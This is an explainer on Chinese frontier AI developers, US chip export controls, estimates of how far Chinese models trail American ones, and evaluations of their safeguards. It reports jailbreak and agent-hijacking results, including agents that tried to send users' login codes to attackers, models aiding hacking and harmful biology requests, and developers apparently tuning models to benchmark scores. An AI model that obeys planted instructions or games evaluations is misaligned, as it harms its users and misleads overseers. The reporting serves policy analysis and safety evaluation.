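# Chinese AI developers, export controls and the safety of frontier AI built abroad

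## The concern and the argument behind it

Several companies in China train general-purpose AI models that trail the best American ones by some months. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training such models and of the machines that make those chips. American officials, AI companies and researchers defend these limits partly on safety grounds. They argue that Chinese developers build powerful AI with weaker protections than their American rivals, and that limits on chips and on access to American models would reduce the danger. Critics answer that American companies use Chinese competition as a reason to avoid regulation at home. Much of the evidence comes from governments, competing laboratories and firms that sell chips, all of which have a stake in the outcome.

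### Who builds frontier AI in China

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make the leading American ones. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists seven leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. The report's summary lists the search company Baidu instead of ByteDance. The term "Chinese developers" covers both companies and state-backed institutes that train models, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory.

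Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large technology companies that can fund AI with income from their older businesses. Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud service, and publishes its Qwen models in many sizes, some small enough to run on a phone. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models. Tencent's main businesses are messaging and games, and it makes the Hunyuan models.

The other four are start-ups. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund. He still owned 67.4% of it after a fundraising round that valued it at US$86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The company became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. Moonshot AI grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3 of July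 2026 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and scored near the top of industry benchmarks. Z.ai, another Tsinghua offshoot, makes the GLM models and earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025, so American firms need a licence to supply it. MiniMax, like Z.ai, has sold shares in Hong Kong.

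The gap between these companies and their American rivals is larger in revenue and investment than in test scores. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates yearly revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, against about $4 billion for ByteDance's AI business, $2.4 billion for Alibaba's and $500 million for DeepSeek, as reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) gives further Rhodium figures. Chinese companies will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, while American spending on data centres comes to some $800 billion. State funds and related bodies supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, and state investors and mostly state-owned banks supply over 60% in chips and servers. The shortage of money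 affects the start-ups most. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) points out that they have no older business to draw on, so revenue from their models must eventually pay for the chips.

Most Chinese developers publish their best models as *open weights*, which means that anyone may download the parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), openness has won Chinese companies trust and users abroad but reduced their revenue. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can sell the same model. On one day in September 2026, other providers handled 75% of the traffic for Z.ai's GLM-5 on the marketplace OpenRouter, some at lower prices than Z.ai's, according to Epoch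 AI data in DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation argues that Beijing has backed open release partly as a hedge against American limits on computing power. That support may narrow, because in October 2026 China's government proposed export restrictions on the weights of the country's largest models.

*Compute* is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute as China. Chinese developers combine Chinese chips with American ones, which they buy legally, smuggle in or rent in data centres abroad. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in early 2026 that the gap with American models may be widening, and Remler cites his remark as evidence that the chip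 export controls work.

### Safeguards, inputs and controls

Developers guard a model against misuse in two ways. A *model-level safeguard* is part of the model itself, such as a trained refusal to help with a dangerous pathogen. A *system-level safeguard* runs outside the model and works only while the developer hosts it. It may be a classifier (a second program that screens questions and answers), a check on who holds the account, or monitoring for abuse. People who download open weights get the trained refusals, which they can try to remove by further training, but not the developer's system-level safeguards.

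A *jailbreak* is a prompt or technique that makes a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. An *agent* is a model that takes actions on a computer for its user. In *agent hijacking*, someone plants instructions in a web page or e-mail that the agent reads, causing it to act against its user. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models for such weaknesses. Some developers publish a *safety framework*, a policy that states which capabilities count as dangerous, how the company tests for them and what it does when they appear.

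*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Unauthorised distillation* means training on the outputs of a rival company's model in breach of that company's terms. According to Just Security, the campaigns that American companies disclosed in February 2026 used fraudulent accounts and deliberately evaded the providers' defences.

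Two kinds of rule affect these inputs. An *export control* is a legal rule that forbids transferring a technology abroad or to foreign users, or requires a licence to do so. An *access restriction*, imposed by the developer or a government, limits who may use a model that the developer hosts. In early June 2026 the Commerce Department put controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities. It had lifted the controls by the time FDD, a Washington think tank, published its brief *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

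### The argument in five premises

Advocates rarely set the case out step by step. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Chinese models are capable enough to be dangerous.
2. They carry weaker safeguards than American models.
3. Their progress depends in part on American chips and on the outputs of American models.
4. The United States can cut those inputs off.
5. Slower progress abroad lowers the total risk from AI.

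Therefore limits on chips and on access to American models make the world safer.

CNAS (2026) included several of these steps in a summary published in August. It reported that one DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. It also said that Chinese developers build such models by smuggling American-designed chips, using data centres overseas and distilling American models. Anthropic, which competes with these developers, argued for stricter export controls in May 2026, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026).

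The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. If Chinese models could do little harm, missing safeguards would matter little. If they were dangerous but as well protected as American ones, the argument would count against frontier AI in every country. If Chinese laboratories could advance equally fast on domestic chips and their own data, a ban would cost American exporters some sales and change little else. Even if the laboratories did depend on American supplies, a ban would not work as long as smugglers, foreign data centres and false accounts kept those supplies available.

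Even a control that worked perfectly might not make the world safer. It could push Chinese developers to use their scarce compute on capability and skip testing, or it could delay a dangerous model by six months without anyone using the time to prepare. The last premise, that slower progress in one country lowers the risk for everyone, also differs from the others because it is a forecast of how governments and companies will react. The others can be at least partly checked, since testers can measure what a model does and what it refuses, and trade records and company disclosures give some idea of who depends on whom.

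### Three concerns in one word

People who speak of the "danger" of Chinese AI may have any of three things in mind.

| Concern | What goes wrong | Safety or rivalry | Policies that answer it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents and loss of control | A system does harm that nobody intended, or escapes human oversight | Safety | Testing before release, safety frameworks, shared standards, exchange of information about incidents |
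| Misuse by third parties | Criminals, terrorists or other governments use a model for attacks | Safety | Stronger safeguards, decisions about which weights to release, better defences for likely targets |
| Use by the Chinese state | The model works as intended, in the service of a rival government | Rivalry | Export controls, access restrictions, investment limits |

The risk of an accident does not depend on a laboratory's nationality, so the two governments have a common interest in preventing one. China's Commerce Ministry defended its draft export rules as a way to prevent misuse by non-state actors and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Chip controls affect accidents only indirectly, by delaying when a Chinese system becomes powerful enough to cause a large one.

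The risk of misuse by third parties depends on whether a model's weights are public. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights for cyberattacks or other harmful purposes. Chip controls can delay the capability, but they don't add safeguards to a model that is already public. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a more direct remedy, which is to test every model, American or Chinese, for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and to make market access depend on the results. This would govern lawful sellers and hosts, but it would not stop a criminal who has a copy of the weights.

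Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that officials and members of Congress also fear that Beijing will use AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. Safeguards would not remove this concern, because a model that refused every request from a fraudster could still sort intelligence for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and a more reliable model would probably do it better. The military case for chip controls therefore rests on the four premises other than the one about weak safeguards, and "risk" in the last premise means risk to the United States and its allies. For the same reason, a test in which a DeepSeek model helps with a romance scam is evidence about fraud, not about the PLA.

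### The case in *Red Lines*

Remler argues at length for concern, mostly on the grounds that China is a rival of the United States. He says Chinese AI can harm the United States in two ways. The Chinese Communist Party can use the systems itself, or the systems can spread abroad until they arm other adversaries and leave foreign users dependent on China. He traces both to China's political system. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, and he holds that no company is legally or politically able to refuse.

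Remler expects the earliest harm to come from cyberattacks. On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, Chinese models from 2025 could manage routine security testing but needed a person's guidance for attacks with several steps. Remler wrote in June 2026 that Chinese models might be able to carry out such attacks without guidance before the end of the year. By then, Anthropic had documented an almost fully automated campaign in which a group, probably Chinese, used Anthropic's own model. Anthropic could see that campaign and intervene, but if the same group ran a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers, nobody outside could watch its requests or cut it off. Remler adds that DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful requests about hacking less than half as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

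Remler's evidence on biology concerns the models' knowledge and refusals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions in a test of virology laboratory work, compared with a human average of 22.6%. On a separate set of questions about harmful biology, the refusal rate fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao, as the companies moved to models that reason step by step. The rates recovered after public benchmarks exposed the fall. Remler infers that the developers patch their models to match published scores. He admits that nobody knows how far such results translate into actual misuse.

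The report's claims about military use are more cautious than its title. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, analysed procurement records and found PLA units adopting systems from Alibaba and DeepSeek, in some cases for intelligence tasks. Researchers at Beihang University, which works closely with the PLA, have filed patents for using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms. Remler judges the models good enough for analysis and planning but still too immature for weapons, where electricity, signal delay and jamming are all problems.

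Ordinary users face other risks. CAISI found that DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails and gave away passwords. CAISI also asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and counted Chinese Communist Party talking points in the answers. In Chinese, the first version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 9.3% and a version released four months later scored 25.7%, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the slant comes from the weights and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

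Remler concludes that governments should focus more on what Chinese systems can do and less on how many months they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyber campaign on its own threatens American networks whether or not a better American model exists. This strengthens the premise about dangerous capability but complicates the premise about slowing China down, because a wider American lead does not provide protection by itself. Controls help to the extent that they delay particular abilities, and Remler suggests setting goals accordingly, such as keeping certain kinds of autonomous hacking out of reach until after 2028.

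The report has weaknesses. Many of its most striking figures come from R1, which was well over a year old when the report appeared. Remler credits R1 with matching the technical abilities of Claude Opus 4.5, yet his own chart of CyBench scores shows a widening American lead. He leaves loss of control mostly to other researchers because it is not specific to China. He favours tighter export controls, but his six recommendations are mainly about gathering information, which he thinks the government needs before it can calibrate harsher measures. The first is for the Commerce Department to publish an assessment of each major Chinese release within 72 hours, with $10–20 million a year for CAISI's work on China.

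### China as a reason not to regulate

The main opposing view starts from the observation that technology companies and investors invoke China when they want to block regulation or win favorable rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, brought notes to a congressional hearing that included a reply in case senators proposed breaking up his company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites the notes as an early example. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the same pattern in AI. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign site which warned that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's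 AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, find the same reasoning in government. They quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. They argue that racing rewards speed over testing and gives laboratories an excuse for neglecting safety. Both Democrats and conservatives have made this complaint. Axios (2025) reported that the Democratic senator Chris Murphy called the claim that regulation would make the United States lose the race a "fraud", and the Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* makes a conservative case for keeping state rules on AI.

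Critics also dispute this account of China's goals. The China scholar Chan said in written testimony to Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and offices, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence. That describes the government better than the companies, since Remler reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all pursue general intelligence.

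A self-serving argument can still be sound, and Transformer grants that some who make this one are sincere. (Remler's report and Transformer share a funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving.) Supporting chip controls also doesn't imply supporting deregulation. The 80,000 Hours piece calls for AI developers to be ready to slow down and for the chip controls to be enforced. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warns that China is close behind and concludes that his company should sell it more chips. David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that "every month counts" in the contest and pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad.

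Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can withhold the most important inputs, and this part of their critique does apply to the five premises. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model. But rivals learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies spread far more slowly. Rivals have been unable for decades to replicate the machines that print the most advanced chips, because those machines depend on factories, capital and skills that nobody can download.

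## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The first premise is that Chinese models are capable enough to be dangerous. Most of the evidence on this compares them with the best American models. Estimates from 2026 put the leading Chinese models about two to nine months behind. Much of that range comes from using different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

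### Why researchers count in months

*Capability lag* is the time between an American model reaching a level of measured capability and a Chinese model matching it. If an American model first reaches some score in January and a Chinese model first does so in August, the lag is seven months.

The size of the gap in points or percentages depends heavily on the test. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put it at only 3%, based on LiveBench benchmark scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores from another collection of benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, a gap of 28%. Even a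 much weaker model scores close to the best one on an easy test, so a small gap may mean that the models are similar or that the questions are too simple. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the distance between the two countries' top models had "closed almost completely", but it also warned of growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks.

A lag measured in months is easier to compare across tests and has a practical meaning for defenders. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) treats the lag as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

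### The best Chinese models in late 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

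Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model as of late November, on 24 October and published its weights on 5 November. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page first gave the model 55 points, fourth among 215 comparable models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis then rebuilt its index so that developers could not train on most of the test. The score of 47 came after that change, which probably explains most of the drop. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the model 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models rather than 18, possibly using a different version of the index.

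Moonshot's own results for K3.1 Pro are uneven. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists the model at 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On Program Bench, another coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 31.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 65.0%. The Agent Arena leaderboard ranks models by what happens in real users' sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. K3.1 Pro placed first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall.

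### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months. Its method came from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. A low mark can mean a weak student or a hard exam, but if many students answer many questions, a statistician can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together on one scale. CAISI treated models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

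In CAISI's version, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A given difference in capability multiplies the *odds* of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports capability in points, and states in its later assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. A 200-point lead therefore multiplies them by the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

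DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. A gap of about 200 points divides the odds of success by about 3.2. If Opus 4.6 solves a task half the time, which means odds of 1, V4 Pro should have odds of about 0.32, or about a 24% chance of success (0.32 ÷ 1.32). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as V4 Pro, scored 1,260. V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time on tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, and about 88% of the time on easy tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time.

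CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
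| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI estimated the capability of 35 models from 16 benchmarks and plotted each model's estimate against its release date. It then drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The lines are about eight months apart. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

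DeepSeek's technical report is more favourable. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. Both steps make a biased selection or a faulty set-up less likely in CAISI's evaluation.

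The eight-month figure still depends on CAISI's decision to weight the five domains equally. CAISI used only one benchmark each for hacking and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did badly, and estimated the hacking score from only a sample of the tasks. Giving more weight to science and mathematics would shrink the gap. CAISI also belongs to the department that administers the chip controls, and outsiders cannot rerun private tests such as PortBench.

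### Estimates from other testers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a general index. Using this index, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025.

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. In October 2025 it estimated that the open models trailed by three months on average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updates this to four months for the period since January 2026. The paper counts an open model as having caught up once the uncertainty in its score makes that plausible. The lag rises to six months if the open model's central estimate has to match the closed model's.

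The same data can support an even longer lag. Edwards and Emberson report an average gap of eight points, which they compare to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gain takes about seven months. So the headline estimates of four months from Epoch and eight from CAISI conflict less than they seem to.

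UK AISI estimates from hacking tests alone that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave the two models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on a network that requires 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

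*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, gives the shortest estimate of V4 Pro's lag, 2.2 months. It matches each open model to the earliest closed model with the same Artificial Analysis score. By this method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

Estimates from the last months of 2026 differ. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It suggests the lag could reach nine months, partly based on reports that tighter chip limits are slowing Chinese developers. EconoTimes reported in December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a closed American model within 93 days on a measure called the Progress Index. That figure covers only one American model, which may not have been the best available.

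In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, writes that evaluations over the past year consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, while many people in Washington still said China was catching up. They often cited China's engineers or its electricity supply. Qian responds that most leading Chinese researchers in the United States have stayed there, and that extra electricity is of little use without advanced chips.

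### Why the estimates differ

Chinese models tend to trail American ones by less on public benchmarks than on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or close copies, sometimes by accident, because the questions circulate online. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. CAISI still agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding.

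Studies also differ in which models they compare. "Chinese" and "open" models overlap but are not the same group, since OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some smaller models, while Alibaba offers Qwen 4 only as a hosted service. A study of open models can therefore miss a strong closed Chinese one. The lag of open models matters more for misuse by third parties, while the best model inside China matters for use by the Chinese state, whether or not its developer has published it.

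Gaps in the data can also make a lag look shorter than it is. If nobody ran a benchmark on the first American model able to pass a threshold, the lag is measured from a later American model. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares the dates on which the first open and the first closed model crossed each threshold, and tries to correct for such gaps by discarding a threshold when an important model is missing. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which thresholds to discard, and the human authors overruled some of its decisions.

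All of these estimates rely on release dates, because companies announce those but seldom say when they finished training. A developer that spends five months testing a finished model looks five months slower than one that releases immediately. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese ones do, Chinese developers are further behind than release dates suggest. CAISI's chart covers only publicly released models. Epoch's data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics, but without a score. Public evidence is not enough to determine how large the gap is between unreleased models.

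### What the lag means for danger

Benchmarks may overstate the ability of models whose developers tuned them to the tests. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with it, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks itself, so the results are weak evidence of parity. But tuning does not explain all of the progress. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic to do. *GLM-5.3* (Interconnects, 2026) considers whether Z.ai's results are real, and offers long experience and skill as the simplest explanation for them. UK AISI, by contrast, notes that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made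 no special effort to get the best out of them.

A lag can also stay constant in months while the difference in ability grows. Suppose the longest task that the leading model can complete doubles in length every four months, and a rival trails by eight months. The rival's longest task is then always a quarter as long. As the leader progresses from four-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, the rival progresses from one hour to ten, and the difference grows from three hours to 30. Sudden jumps also make the lag harder to project. In April 2026 UK AISI saw some of the largest increases in hacking ability it had ever recorded, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag did not predict whether open models would repeat those increases.

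Remler argued that a model can trail and still be dangerous. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American assessment, yet completed a simulated network attack in one of ten runs. Attackers may even prefer a trailing model because it is cheaper. UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both models solved every time.

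Scores on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, suggest that a trailing model may reach an earlier frontier within months. CAISI measured 32% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, while the leading American models in that assessment averaged about 76%. A few months later, Moonshot itself reported 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, though its settings may have differed from CAISI's. Moonshot's results table also listed GPT-6 Astra at 100%.

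## What tests show about safeguards in Chinese models

The second premise is that Chinese models carry weaker safeguards than American ones. DeepSeek's models failed badly in most of the relevant tests in both 2025 and 2026, but results for other Chinese developers vary. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known hijacking attack that American government testers tried on it. In a separate study of AI agents, attacks succeeded slightly more often against an OpenAI model than against two Chinese ones.

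### DeepSeek's results in 2025

Cisco, which sells network and security products, and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 in early 2025. They ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. According to SecurityWeek, all 50 attempts succeeded. Each of the five American models in the comparison blocked at least one attempt.

CAISI published a larger evaluation in September 2025. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarised it in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Of the American models, only gpt-oss has open weights.

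In the jailbreak test, CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, while the American reference models responded to 8%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models on requests for things such as phishing messages and malware. The gap is too wide for small differences in grading to reverse it.

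The 12-fold difference in agent hijacking mentioned earlier also comes from this evaluation. It is the average difference between agents running R1-0528 and agents running American frontier models in a simulated environment. The ratio depends heavily on how rarely the American models failed, so the underlying rates are more informative. Ticong reports that in one task, agents running DeepSeek's R1 tried to send users' login codes to an attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

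The set-up may have slightly favored the American models. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights, but that can only be true of the open models. CAISI must have used GPT-5 and Opus 4 through a hosted service, where system-level safeguards could have blocked some requests.

The results also depend on which models CAISI tested. Hansen, in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, points out that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, an American model known for producing misinformation and hateful language. The evaluation therefore compares DeepSeek with two of the more careful American companies and provides little evidence about the rest. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) notes that CAISI also did not test DeepSeek V3.2, which came out the same week.

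CAISI did this work under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation a political attack. He develops models without safeguards, so he has a stake in this. He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, but attributes this to a smaller budget for safety training and to the weaker protections of open models in general. He also stresses that CAISI found no spyware or hidden back doors in the weights. NIST doesn't allege any in its summary. The findings concern what users and attackers can make the models do.

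### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek had more than half a year to respond before it released V4 Pro in April 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the model for FAR.AI, a research organisation that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. They asked it for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4 Pro refused every direct request, but simple jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. One of the jailbreaks that worked had circulated publicly since the previous version of the model.

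Struppek and colleagues attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own hosted service, so any system-level safeguards DeepSeek ran there also failed. The CAISI evaluation could not have shown this because CAISI ran the weights itself. The FAR.AI study is strong evidence that V4 Pro's protections are poor, but it included no American model, so it doesn't show how much better one would have done against the same attacks.

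The result also shows why refusal rates for direct requests are a bad guide. By that measure V4 Pro was perfect.

### A better result for GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most detailed public tests of a Chinese model's safeguards. The results were mixed.

| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with public attacks | CAISI chose the best of 31 known attacks for each of four malicious tasks, and hid them in e-mails, calendar events or documents | No attack succeeded |
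| Hijacking with tailored attacks | An automated system searched for attacks that worked on the particular model, using one malicious task | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less long than closed American ones |
| Malicious hacking requests | 30 single requests with a stated harmful purpose, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them |
| Writing working attacks | Ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
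| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |

GLM-5.2 refused a hacking request when the user stated a harmful purpose, but it did similar technical work when the user didn't state one. Any developer would find it hard to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, because security staff also write attacks to check whether a flaw in their software is dangerous. Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker who used one successfully could still get a less useful answer than a plain question would produce.

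The biology result is less favourable, but CAISI did not check whether the models' answers were correct. It measured whether they answered and in how much detail, so a confident but wrong answer would count against GLM-5.2 as much as a dangerous one.

CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched on, including any filters for dangerous subjects, as members of the public would encounter them. It ran the Chinese models without adding such safeguards, as people who download the weights would. The comparison is a fair test of which models a criminal could misuse more easily, but the extra protection on the American models makes it a poor measure of how well each developer trained its models.

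In the same assessment, CAISI measured hacking ability with the American models' system-level safeguards switched off and their trained refusals left in place. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. The trained refusals did not stop the American models from writing attacks either. For technical hacking work without a stated harmful purpose, much of the American advantage in safeguards probably lies in the filters around the model.

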